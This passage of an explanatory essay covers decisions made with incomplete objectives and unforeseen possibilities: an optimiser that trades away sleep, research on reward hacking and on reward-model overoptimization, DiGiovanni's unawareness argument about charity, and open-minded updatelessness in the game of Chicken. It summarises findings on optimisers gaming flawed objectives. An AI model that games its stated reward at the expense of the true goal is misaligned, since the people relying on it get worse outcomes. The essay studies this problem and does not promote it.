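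The program helps until no wasted time is left, so early success is poor evidence that the objective was complete. The last row depends on the assumption that losing nearly all your sleep is disastrous. If your utility were just the sum of the hours, it would rise from 8 to 16 and stay there however little you slept.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that holding the attributes the objective omits at their current levels can help, as can letting the person revise the objective as the program runs. Holding sleep at 4 would stop the program at the second row, which is better than where you started but not as good as eight hours of each (4.16). However, the program can hold sleep fixed only if its model of the world includes sleep. Revising the objective requires less foresight, but you have to notice the problem in time.

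Later work supports the worry in other settings. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues examine when doing better on a machine's stated objective can never mean doing worse on the true one. If the machine can choose any policy, including randomised ones, this is possible only when the two objectives rank policies the same way or one of them ranks all policies equally. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models to score well with an imperfect judge and used a larger judge to represent the true objective. The larger judge's scores rose and then fell as training went on. This resembles the table above, although the imperfect judge was a flawed measure of quality rather than a list with an item missing.

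### When most of what matters is unforeseen

The problem is worst for someone who cares equally about everyone, wherever and whenever they live. In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni wrote a series of posts, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, arguing that such a person may have no reason to prefer one course of action to another. Most of the effects of a donation, for example, lie in a distant future that we can describe only vaguely or not at all, so DiGiovanni argues that we can't justify a precise estimate of its total value, only a wide range.

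Suppose the effects you can foresee make one charity better than another by 10 units, but the unforeseen effects could shift the comparison by 1,000 either way. The difference is then between −990 and 1,010, so you can't say which is better. A doctor comparing two treatments might face a range of only 8 to 12, because unforeseen effects on a single patient are usually limited.

Having no reason to think the unforeseen effects favour either charity is not a reason to think they cancel out, though it is sometimes offered as one. If they did cancel out exactly, one extra pound of foreseeable benefit should be enough to decide between the charities, and it is hard to be confident of that.

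We could instead rely on experience, as Steele and Stefánsson recommend for new technologies. Dekel and colleagues note that you can choose a route to work without thinking about ambulances or roadworks if you have a good estimate of how long each route takes. But nobody can check an estimate of a donation's total effect on the rest of history the way a commuter can check her travel time. DiGiovanni doubts that success with nearer goals shows that we are good at improving that total effect.

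Others would save their money or pay for research until we know more. DiGiovanni objects that saving and research have unforeseen effects too. Having to choose doesn't show that you have ranked the options, as with the jobs of teacher and ship's engineer, so it isn't a good reason to insist on a single best guess.

DiGiovanni's argument seems strong if the range is that wide. But the width is a judgment about things nobody has thought of, and a critic who wants to narrow it needs evidence as much as DiGiovanni does. The argument also doesn't affect other reasons for acting. You can still keep a promise or help a neighbour, even if you have no idea how this will affect the total welfare of everyone who will ever live.

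### Reopening earlier plans

Keeping your options open has a drawback when other people respond to your commitments. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who is known never to swerve has an advantage, so both drivers are under pressure to commit early, before they have had time to think. The online post *Open-minded updatelessness* raises the concern that early advanced AI systems might make catastrophic commitments for this reason.

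An updateless agent follows the plan that would have been best to adopt at the start, even if it later learns something that makes the plan look bad. In the post's example, Alice plays against an opponent who perfectly predicts her plan and moves before she does. Suppose she gets 2 if she dares and he swerves, 1 if both swerve, 0 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. If she plans to dare no matter what he does, he predicts this and swerves, so she gets 2.

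Then he dares. It now occurs to Alice for the first time that he might be a "crazy" opponent, who dares whatever she plans. If she should have given this a probability of *p* at the start, her plan had an expected utility of 2(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 2 − 12*p*. Planning to swerve when he dares would have guaranteed 0, since an ordinary opponent would have responded to that plan by daring too. Daring was therefore the better plan only if *p* was less than 1/6.

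A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and dares anyway. This can leave the agent without instructions, for example if it discovers a rule that forbids the planned move. An open-minded agent revises its plan to the one it should have made if it had thought of the possibility at the start. If *p* is 1/4, Alice swerves. If *p* is 1/10, she still dares, because that would have been the best plan from the start, even though she can now infer that she is facing a crazy opponent and will crash.

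An ordinary opponent can exploit this if *p* is 1/4. By daring, he makes Alice think of crazy opponents, and she swerves. She gets 0, whereas her original plan would have got her 2 against him. The post shows that an agent can't always follow the plan it judges best once it is more aware and also avoid such exploitation. It recommends following that plan, arguing that avoiding exploitation isn't worth sticking to a commitment the agent now thinks it should never have made.
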